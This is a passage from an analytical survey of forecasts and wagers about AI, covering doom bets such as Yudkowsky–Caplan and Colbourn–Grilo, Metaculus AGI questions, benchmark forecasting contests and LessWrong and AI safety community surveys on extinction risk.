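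The break-even chance of survival also depends on the risk of default. If the chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs pay is q, the break-even chance becomes (1 + r)^13 / 2q. With q at 80% and r at 2%, it rises from 65% to 81%. An optimist then has to be more confident of survival, while a pessimist who knows that they may not pay could accept the bet with an estimate of extinction risk of only 19%. One commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the value of the bet depended most on whether both sides or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's likelihood of paying was connected to how strongly he believed in the danger.

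### Yudkowsky's disclaimer

Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment under the announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Both times he had agreed with the superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky proposed to exploit Caplan's talent for winning and his own for losing by betting that AI would destroy the world. The terms repeated the joke by requiring Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save it.

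Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", which he thought seemed important to emphasise. He allowed that readers might still draw conclusions from the fact that, when he imagined what he could ask of Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably request. This suggests real worry about the 2020s but does not state a probability.

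So the bet is not evidence that Yudkowsky in 2017 put the risk of extinction by 2030 above 35%. Of the well-known bets about AI, it is the clearest example of one that does not record a belief. He made the disclaimer on 17 January 2017, the same day as the first comments, so it can't be an excuse he thought of after losing. Another commenter pointed out that the stakes were trivial compared with a person's income over 13 years, which makes the bet weak evidence of sincerity.

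### Yudkowsky's bets of 2008 and 2012

One person who commented on the announcement had already made a bet with Yudkowsky in 2008, under the name "Unknown". LessWrong's *Bets registry*, a list of wagers between members of the site, records the wording. Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone designs a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness" and the world doesn't end. Friendliness was Yudkowsky's term for an AI having goals that are good for humanity. The bet has no deadline.

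Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 1% chance that he will have to pay. That chance is the chance that someone builds such an AI multiplied by the chance that the world survives it. To at least break even, he would have to put survival at 1.25% or less if he thought the chance of someone building it was 80%, but only at 10% or less if he thought that chance was 10%. The odds of 100 to 1 could therefore partly reflect doubt that anyone would build a superintelligence in this careless way, as well as confidence in doom if someone did.

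This bet is closer than the 2017 one to what people actually dispute, because it is about whether the world can survive a superintelligence whose makers ignored its goals. But the wording could make it very hard to settle. The leading AI companies employ people to work on alignment, so if one of them built a superintelligence and everyone lived, Yudkowsky could reasonably say that its makers had paid some attention to Friendliness.

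LessWrong also lists a bet that Yudkowsky made in 2012 with a member called MixedNuts, who put up $100 against an inflation-adjusted $200 in 2112. MixedNuts wins if the Earth still exists in its current form, with disease, old age, work and natural birth. The bet amounts to a century-long loan to Yudkowsky at a real rate of 0.7% a year. At 2%, $100 would grow to about $724, so Yudkowsky should have accepted even if he was certain to lose. He would also win if a wonderful future did away with disease, so the bet isn't strictly about extinction.

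### Colbourn's bets of 2024 and 2026

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has bet on extinction within a much shorter time. Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) describes the bet, which was modelled on Caplan's. Grilo had given mostly to AI safety but had come to think animal welfare was a better use of money, and wanted to win more to donate. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year over the next decade. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and doom was about 90% likely if it came.

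Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo did a version of the break-even calculation before agreeing. Global shares had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900, so €10,000 would otherwise grow by about 20% over the 3.67 years of the bet. Grilo therefore needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum to break even. Since he thought extinction almost impossible, this threshold reflected how much he had to trust Colbourn to pay.

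In 2026 Colbourn made a similar bet with Caplan. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The other terms were the same as in 2017. Caplan called it a much better deal than the bet with Yudkowsky because the money would double in less than four years. But Caplan also argued that people who expect doom should conclude the opposite, because AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

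Changing the exponent in the formula gives the minimum risk for each bet, assuming the pessimist cares only about expected money and will certainly pay if they lose.

| Pessimist and optimist | Years until repayment | Equivalent real interest rate | Minimum risk if r is 2% | Minimum risk if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | 3.67 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
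| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | just under 4 | about 19% | 46% | 39% |

The shorter bets imply a much higher annual risk. If the risk is spread evenly over time, 46% in about four years is roughly 15% a year, while 35% over 13 years is about 3% a year. The interest rate also matters less over a short period, so the minimum risk a shorter bet implies changes little whether the rate is 2% or 5%.

Colbourn's stated beliefs roughly match these numbers. In the discussion under Grilo's post, he gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay because of doom. Grilo added that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose slightly. But he also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the period if the world survived. Someone who can count on such returns would profit from the bet even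 if they thought extinction impossible.

Critics told Colbourn that he could have borrowed more cheaply. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might rise above 15%. At 10% he would owe about €14,200 after 3.67 years, and at 15% about €16,700. Both are well below the €20,000 he promised Grilo, even before the inflation adjustment. The loan would have been cheaper whatever he believed about AI, though it would have tied up assets and exposed him to rising rates.

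Colbourn bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. He also thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when the real gain is publicity. The complaint has some merit, but Colbourn's bet with Grilo is still a better record than Yudkowsky's with Caplan. Colbourn stated a probability and defended it in public, so readers don't have to infer his belief from the odds alone.

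### Should people who expect doom borrow heavily?

Caplan has never met an "AI doomer", someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argues that they obviously would do so if they took their view seriously.

If only expected money matters, Caplan is right. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within four years and borrows $100,000 for that long at 8% above inflation will owe about $136,000. Their expected repayment is only $68,000, so they should borrow as much as anyone will lend.

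Most people, though, get less from each extra dollar as they spend more. Suppose someone has $90,000 to divide between the years before a deadline and an equally long period after it, earns no interest, and gets satisfaction in each period that rises with the logarithm of spending. They do best to spend 1/(1 + s) of the money before the deadline, where s is the chance of survival. Someone certain of surviving spends $45,000 in each period. Someone who puts the chance at 50% spends $60,000 before the deadline and keeps $30,000. Even someone who puts it at 10% should keep about $8,000. So people who expect doom soon should save less, as Caplan's argument suggests, but they shouldn't necessarily run up debts that would ruin them if they survived. A reader of *You can't really bet on doom* argued similarly that if there is a 95% chance that the universe will vanish overnight, you plan for the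 5% chance that it won't.

The essay gives several other reasons why believers in doom might behave normally. They may be right about the danger but wrong about the date. Someone who borrows until 2030 loses the bet if the catastrophe comes in 2032, and still suffers the catastrophe. Different disasters also call for different preparations, so a person who fears both nuclear war and a slow loss of human control has no obvious financial plan. Living strangely carries a social penalty, especially for people trying to persuade officials that the danger is real. The essay also reports that people who know they are dying change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. If so, ordinary saving is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own forecast.

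Caplan's argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain of extinction. The essay quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account of a computer science professor who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether the professor was saving for retirement or for the children's education, the professor avoided the question. An ordinary retirement plan needs some explanation from someone who is 99% sure, but not from someone who gives extinction a 5% chance over a century.

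The essay recommends betting instead on intermediate events, where the winner can collect. AI researchers have made such bets on what AI will be able to do and how fast the economy will grow.

### The kind of AI

Caplan and Colbourn could reuse the 2017 terms unchanged in 2026, although language models had become the leading form of AI in the meantime, because nothing in the terms depended on how the AI works. They refer to an AGI outside human control but don't specify whether programmers write it by hand or train it on text, how it gets its goals, or how it kills people. In 2008 Yudkowsky and "Unknown" specified only that the AI's makers had ignored Friendliness. The repayment condition in Grilo's contract does not mention AI. Colbourn owes nothing if he and his heirs are dead, whatever the cause.

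Fox and Hanson made a more specific bet about advanced AI before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. They bet the future value of $3,000 in shares on which kind of AGI would first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if it is based closely on emulations of human brains, and Fox wins if it is based on anything else. "Anything else" includes both language models and the hand-written programs that Yudkowsky assumed in 2006, so Fox could win without having expected either one.

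## Forecasting questions about language models, 2019 to 2026

Caplan could reuse his 2017 terms in 2026 because they left out how the AI would work. Forecasting sites have to be more specific about what an AI can do, since someone must eventually decide the answer to each question.

### Two questions about general AI

The two most popular AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are about when someone will announce a general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), from January, has easier tests than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), from August.

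| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Interpret ambiguous sentences, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Answer expert-level questions on any subject, and pass programming interviews |
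| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a Lego set |

The table partly follows Alexander's summary of the strong question. Alexander adds that under both questions the system must be able to explain its choices to the judges. A copy of the strong question, posted on another site as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, defines an AI system as "a single unified software system", so a company can't qualify by combining the results of separate programs.

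Users answer by giving a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus combines these into a community forecast and publishes its median and the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75%. It also calculates a second forecast that weights users more heavily if they have been right before. When a system seems to meet the criteria, the site decides whether it does, and users gain or lose points depending on how their forecasts compare with other people's. Both questions stay open until about 2200, and users can assign some probability to later dates. In early 2025, the forecast for the strong question included a 1.7% probability of a later date. The curves that researchers fitted to the 2016 survey made it much harder to represent the view that human-level AI may never come.

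### How the dates moved

The forecast for the weak question started at about 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model than any before it, then rose by about 15 years and was still high in early 2021. Around April 2022 it dropped below its earlier low, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed it much. Alexander found that the forecast for the strong question had followed roughly the same pattern, which suggests that forecasters were reacting to AI progress in general rather than to news about particular tests.

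Most commenters attributed the 2022 drop to Google's paper on PaLM, a language model no more sophisticated than GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. A month later the AI company DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Users who moved their dates at about the same time gave different reasons. One, called TryingToPredictFuture, thought PaLM showed that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically, without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Another had already thought it plausible that larger models would keep improving at a predictable rate, and moved their date because the new results removed some of the doubt. TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, complained that the community's dates had been wildly out of line with progress all along. Daniel Kokotajlo, who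 then worked at OpenAI, returned to the question that spring after two years away and changed his forecast mostly because he had thought the problem through again. He added that striking news often leads people to revisit their forecasts and discuss them.

The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much PaLM surprised people, because only part of it came from surprise. People were also correcting forecasts they could have corrected a year earlier.

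*Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, an interview, gives another reason why forecasts jump. Each day without a breakthrough is slight evidence that general AI is further off, so forecasters should keep moving their dates slightly later. Lawsen suspects that they forget to do this and then react strongly to each big event. But Metaculus users did move the date later after GPT-3, by far more than a few quiet months could justify, and Alexander could find almost no reason for the change.

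Both forecasts have changed less dramatically since then. The median for the weak question was October 2027 in October 2025. Metaculus gave June 2028 in mid-2026 and 3 September 2027 in the second half of 2026, when the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The forecast for the strong question was April 2030 in early 2025, and the median was June 2033 that October. In the second half of 2026 Metaculus gave 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

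### What the criteria measure now

The weak question's date moved by only six weeks, surprisingly little for a year of very fast progress. The criteria are probably part of the reason. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, judged that AI had passed three of the four tests. By his count, GPT-3 had passed the test of ambiguous sentences, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

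But those are three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all four requirements. It also disqualifies a system that has trained on ten or more SAT exams. Leading models have probably seen more than that, because companies train them on so much of the web, but outsiders usually can't check. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. A judge might expose a modern chatbot just by asking for something its makers trained it to refuse.

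In 2022 TemetNosce was already more worried about whether any particular AI would take all the tests than about whether an AI could pass them within a decade. Whether one will take them now looks like the main uncertainty. The September 2027 date is partly a forecast of when somebody will arrange the tests under rules written before chatbots were common, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters think AI can do.

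The strong question has drawn the opposite complaint, that its criteria are too easy to meet. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small play-money market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet the criteria won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Yet a program that could do all office work would still fail the question if it couldn't assemble the Lego set.

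### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

Questions about a single test score are easier to settle. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind about four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving a range of probabilities and a central estimate.

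Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high-school to professional level. GPT-3 had scored 44% on it. MATH consists of high-school mathematics contest problems, on which the best model had scored about 7%. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. Planned Obsolescence quotes their conclusion that, if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models.

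| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

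The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the previous record at 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have underestimated the progress that followed, since they did not expect AI to reach 52% until 2025.

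The forecasters' errors were partly excusable, because the prizes came to about $20 per person for each forecast and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that without this limit his MMLU range would have had a 40% chance of containing the result. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no limit on the range. AI reached the group's 75th percentile for 2026 four years early.

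Steinhardt recorded his reaction to the crowd's forecasts but did not publish a number of his own for 2022. In 2021 he called the crowd's forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 "wild", and he doubted that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He thinks most machine-learning researchers expected even less. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. His claim about most researchers is believable, but it rests on his impressions of colleagues who left no dated forecasts.

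Steinhardt did much better with the forecasts he published in July 2022 for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither should have surprised him much. By his own ranking, Metaculus users did about as well as he did, and both did better than the AI experts and superforecasters who took part in a 2022 persuasion tournament. Hypermind came last, with a median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

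Two good forecasts could be luck, but Steinhardt could also check the reasons he had published. He had correctly expected progress on MMLU to come mainly from larger general-purpose models. For MATH, he had listed most of the improvements that mattered but forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

Another participant in the 2022 tournament commented that they had not forecast on the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Such records can therefore lack forecasts from the people who know most about coming models, because those people may be the least free to make them.

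### The Open Philanthropy tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. The results were more mixed than those of Steinhardt's first round, which might suggest that forecasters underrate every kind of AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023.

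To look for bias, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which each true value fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if forecasters are unbiased, and bunch near the top if they expect too little progress. Prieto found no sign of bias across all the questions. When he separated them by subject, however, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

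Prieto also measured accuracy with a log score, which depends on how much probability a forecast puts close to the true value. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.701, against 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, and about 30% of the tournament's forecasts scored below zero. The gap between AI questions and questions in general is smaller for yes-or-no questions. Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or people may have written harder questions about it.

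It isn't clear that all these questions were about AI progress. Prieto points out that the one on the world's top supercomputers concerned machines that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) criticizes the tournament because its questions were not tied to any decision. One was about how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint site by 2030. The answer might improve someone's general picture of the field, but it's hard to think of anyone who would act differently because of it.

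### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, at least the keenest forecasters had learned to expect faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. The project AI Digest recruited them, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad, so this worried group did not represent researchers as a whole.

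| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
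| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

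The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

These respondents were fairly realistic about their own uncertainty on the benchmarks. The ranges they were 80% sure of contained the true score 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini's readers did worse in a similar exercise, which asked for ranges they were 90% sure of (Carlini 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome.

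AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, and that those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the year about as well as the others. This weakens the naive inference that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. Epoch AI suggests that some people expect human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. A year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement with people who expect it sooner.

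By 2026 even optimistic forecasts were proving too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

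Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Lifland co-wrote and many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

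He attributes his errors partly to often placing his forecasts halfway between AI's earlier rate of improvement and the faster rate since 2024. He also misjudged how scores rise. An improvement that doubles a model's score from 2% to 4% would later take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

The underestimation Todd found has exceptions. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that notable individual predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, though people who publish such predictions are more likely than others to expect something impressive. Forecasts for 2026 have still tended to be too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* looks back at predictions from mid-January, and by early March the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already seemed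 clearly too low.

### Capability and danger

These forecasts are good evidence that people underrated language models, especially in mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A MATH score of 50% shows that a model can solve half of a set of contest problems, but not what goals it has or whether people could stop it if it misbehaved. The result supports the premise that AI will become extremely powerful, but not that it will then destroy humanity.

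Some benchmarks bear more directly on risk than others. A high score on Cybench suggests that a model could help a criminal break into computers, but not that it would do so unprompted. In Steinhardt's first round, the only score to fall short of the forecast was on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system resists deliberate attempts to fool it. He found it somewhat worrying that capabilities had improved faster than expected and robustness more slowly.

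The 2025 survey also included questions about risk, based on the levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for a model's ability to act on its own. Both happened. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of threat, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered helping people with basic training to create known ones. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. These questions address dangerous abilities more directly than MATH scores do, but their answers depend on a company's judgement of its own products, and most of the questions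 are about what people might do with AI.

*2020 forecasting in review* mentions Metaculus's Ragnarök series, which began in 2018 and gives probabilities for various disasters. The AI question in that series is whether an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened this century. It doesn't specify the kind of failure, which could be an AI pursuing the wrong goal, its makers losing control of a weapon, or something else.

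Another Metaculus question, "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", doesn't name a mechanism in its title either. In the second half of 2026, its 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance. A high forecast could never have earned them points, because no one would be alive to receive them if it proved right. Even if all 168 were sincere, the 1% doesn't show why they thought extinction unlikely. One forecaster might think AGI will understand and share human values, while another might think it won't but expect people to switch it off in time.

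## Surveys of the AI safety community, 2009 to 2026

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its 1% forecast for extinction is weak evidence of what the people who warn about AI believe. Several survey organisers have questioned those people directly, starting in 2009 with readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, and later turning to professional AI safety researchers. The organisers asked respondents how worried they were and when they expected advanced AI, but rarely what kind of AI they expected.

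### The LessWrong censuses

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong census in 2009. He asked respondents for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, and for the year of the Singularity, roughly the time when an intelligence greater than ours transforms the world. Starting in 2011, respondents also picked the catastrophe they thought most threatening from a list that included "unfriendly AI". A dash in the table means the published results include no figure.

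| Year | Respondents | Picked unfriendly AI | Picked an engineered pandemic | Median chance of avoiding catastrophe until 2100 | Median year of the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | 80% | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 17.8% | 80% | 2080 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 80% | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2% | 22.8% | 80% | 2089 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 20.6% | 80% | 2090 |

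AI was never the most common answer, even on the site most closely associated with the argument that AI could kill everyone. In 2011, one reader found this odd, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays. Another replied that if 83.5% had picked AI, people would have called it groupthink.

These percentages show how many respondents picked each risk as the most likely, not how probable they thought it was. Someone who gave engineered pandemics a 6% chance and AI a 5% chance would pick the pandemic, and so would someone who thought dangerous AI was impossible. The 2012 question also covered only disasters before 2100. Many respondents expected the Singularity around then or later, so they may have feared AI but thought another disaster would come first.

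A commenter under *2011 Survey Results* analysed 822 of the responses and found that members with stronger ties to the community were more likely to pick unfriendly AI, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely. The survey's totals therefore understate how worried the core of the community was. The commenter measured ties by members' time in the community, how much of the Sequences they had read, and how many points other members had given their posts. The analysis can't show whether reading Yudkowsky persuaded people or whether people he had not persuaded left.

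Between 2009 and 2014 the median date for the Singularity moved from 58 years away to 76, even though neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. This may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the site grew quickly and only about 40% of the 2013 respondents had taken part the year before. The question was also poor because it didn't define the Singularity, and in 2009 a single answer of 100,000 AD pushed the mean to the year 9899. One reader pointed out that the question worked badly for people who doubt the Singularity will ever happen. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance it never happens has only 55% to spread over all future years. Their 50% date has to be late enough to include about 91% of that 55%, so it could be very late even if they think the Singularity will probably come early if it comes at all.

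The survival question also had a misleading label, "P(Global catastrophic risk)", although it asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A respondent to a later census warned that people skimming the form could easily give the chance of a catastrophe instead. Someone who meant to report a 20% risk would then appear to expect an 80% risk. A few such mistakes would hardly affect the median, but they could noticeably lower the mean, which ranged from 68% to 73%.

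Organisers seldom asked how advanced AI would develop. In 2009, 114 people chose between two versions of the Singularity, and 75% preferred Yudkowsky's, based on rapidly self-improving AI, to Robin Hanson's, based on emulated brains. *Survey*, another early LessWrong questionnaire, was unusual in covering separate premises. It included questions on how likely a human-level AI on a supercomputer with an internet connection would be to become superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely human extinction would be if people built AI badly. These questions covered the sudden jump in ability on which Bostrom's argument depended, but not whether the AI would be hand-written or trained, or whether it would be trained on text.

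*2022 Survey Results* reports that turnout reached 3,083 in 2016, when the organisers also sought out people who had moved to other sites. It then fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, and rose to 186 in 2022. The census was therefore smallest in the year GPT-3 came out, when a record of the community's reaction would have been most useful.

### The forecasting threads of 2020

In a 2020 thread, a few months after GPT-3's release, LessWrong members posted probability curves for when human-level AI would arrive. In another thread that year, they did the same for an existential catastrophe from any cause. The contributors were volunteers who could see each other's answers, and they did not all mean the same thing by human-level AI.

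Neither thread required anyone to predict what language models would do, though people could explain their curves. Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, described one possible route to AGI that started with a human-level language model, then added vision, then the ability to act in the world. AI companies have since taken much the same route. His description is the most specific expectation about language models in any of these community records, but it was one person's view, and he had already seen GPT-3.

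### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey in May 2021 to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to pass it to colleagues who worked on long-term AI questions. About 117 people received it, and 44 replied.

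Both questions asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable overall than it could have been, one because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and the other because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". For the research question, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge effort, such as one where ten thousand top researchers could work on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived.

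| Respondents | Too little research: mean | Too little research: median | Unintended behaviour: mean | Unintended behaviour: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Other named employers (22 people) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | – | – | 45% | 35% |

The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer were far more pessimistic than those who named another employer, but they were too few to account for the high overall figures. Without them, the mean for unintended behaviour would fall only from 40% to about 35%. But some of the people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. The mean among OpenAI staff was 21%, and nobody named DeepMind as their employer.

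Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on the first question and from about 2% to 96% on the second. Some of this spread came from different readings of the questions. One person answered 50% for unintended behaviour, counting futures in which humanity never builds advanced AI and so misses out on its benefits, but said a narrower reading would make it about 15%. People also disagreed about the word "drastically". Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of that potential remains.

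Other differences came from respondents' beliefs about the world. A respondent who gave 20% for too little research and 90% for unintended behaviour thought that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, said that even with more research, developers might apply a known solution badly or not at all, safe systems might lose out to more capable ones, or the problem might be impossible to solve.

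Bensinger did not ask about language models, but one respondent's optional comment described something a little like what they turned out to be. Without mentioning language models, the respondent imagined AI that could stand in for clever people and would behave like a human obsessed with a single subject, not like a machine optimising some fixed function. The respondent still put both risks at 50%, partly because individuals might misuse such AI before society had adapted to it.

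### What insiders expected of each other

Before releasing the results, Bensinger invited people to guess them in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. One commenter, who kept a database of published risk estimates, predicted a median of 6% and a mean of 14% for the research question. The actual figures were 20% and 30%. The commenter correctly expected MIRI staff to be much more worried than others, but guessed too low for both groups, with a mean of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else. The actual means were 70% and 19%. Another forecaster's own answer was 20%, the same as the actual median, but they had expected the median to be 10%.

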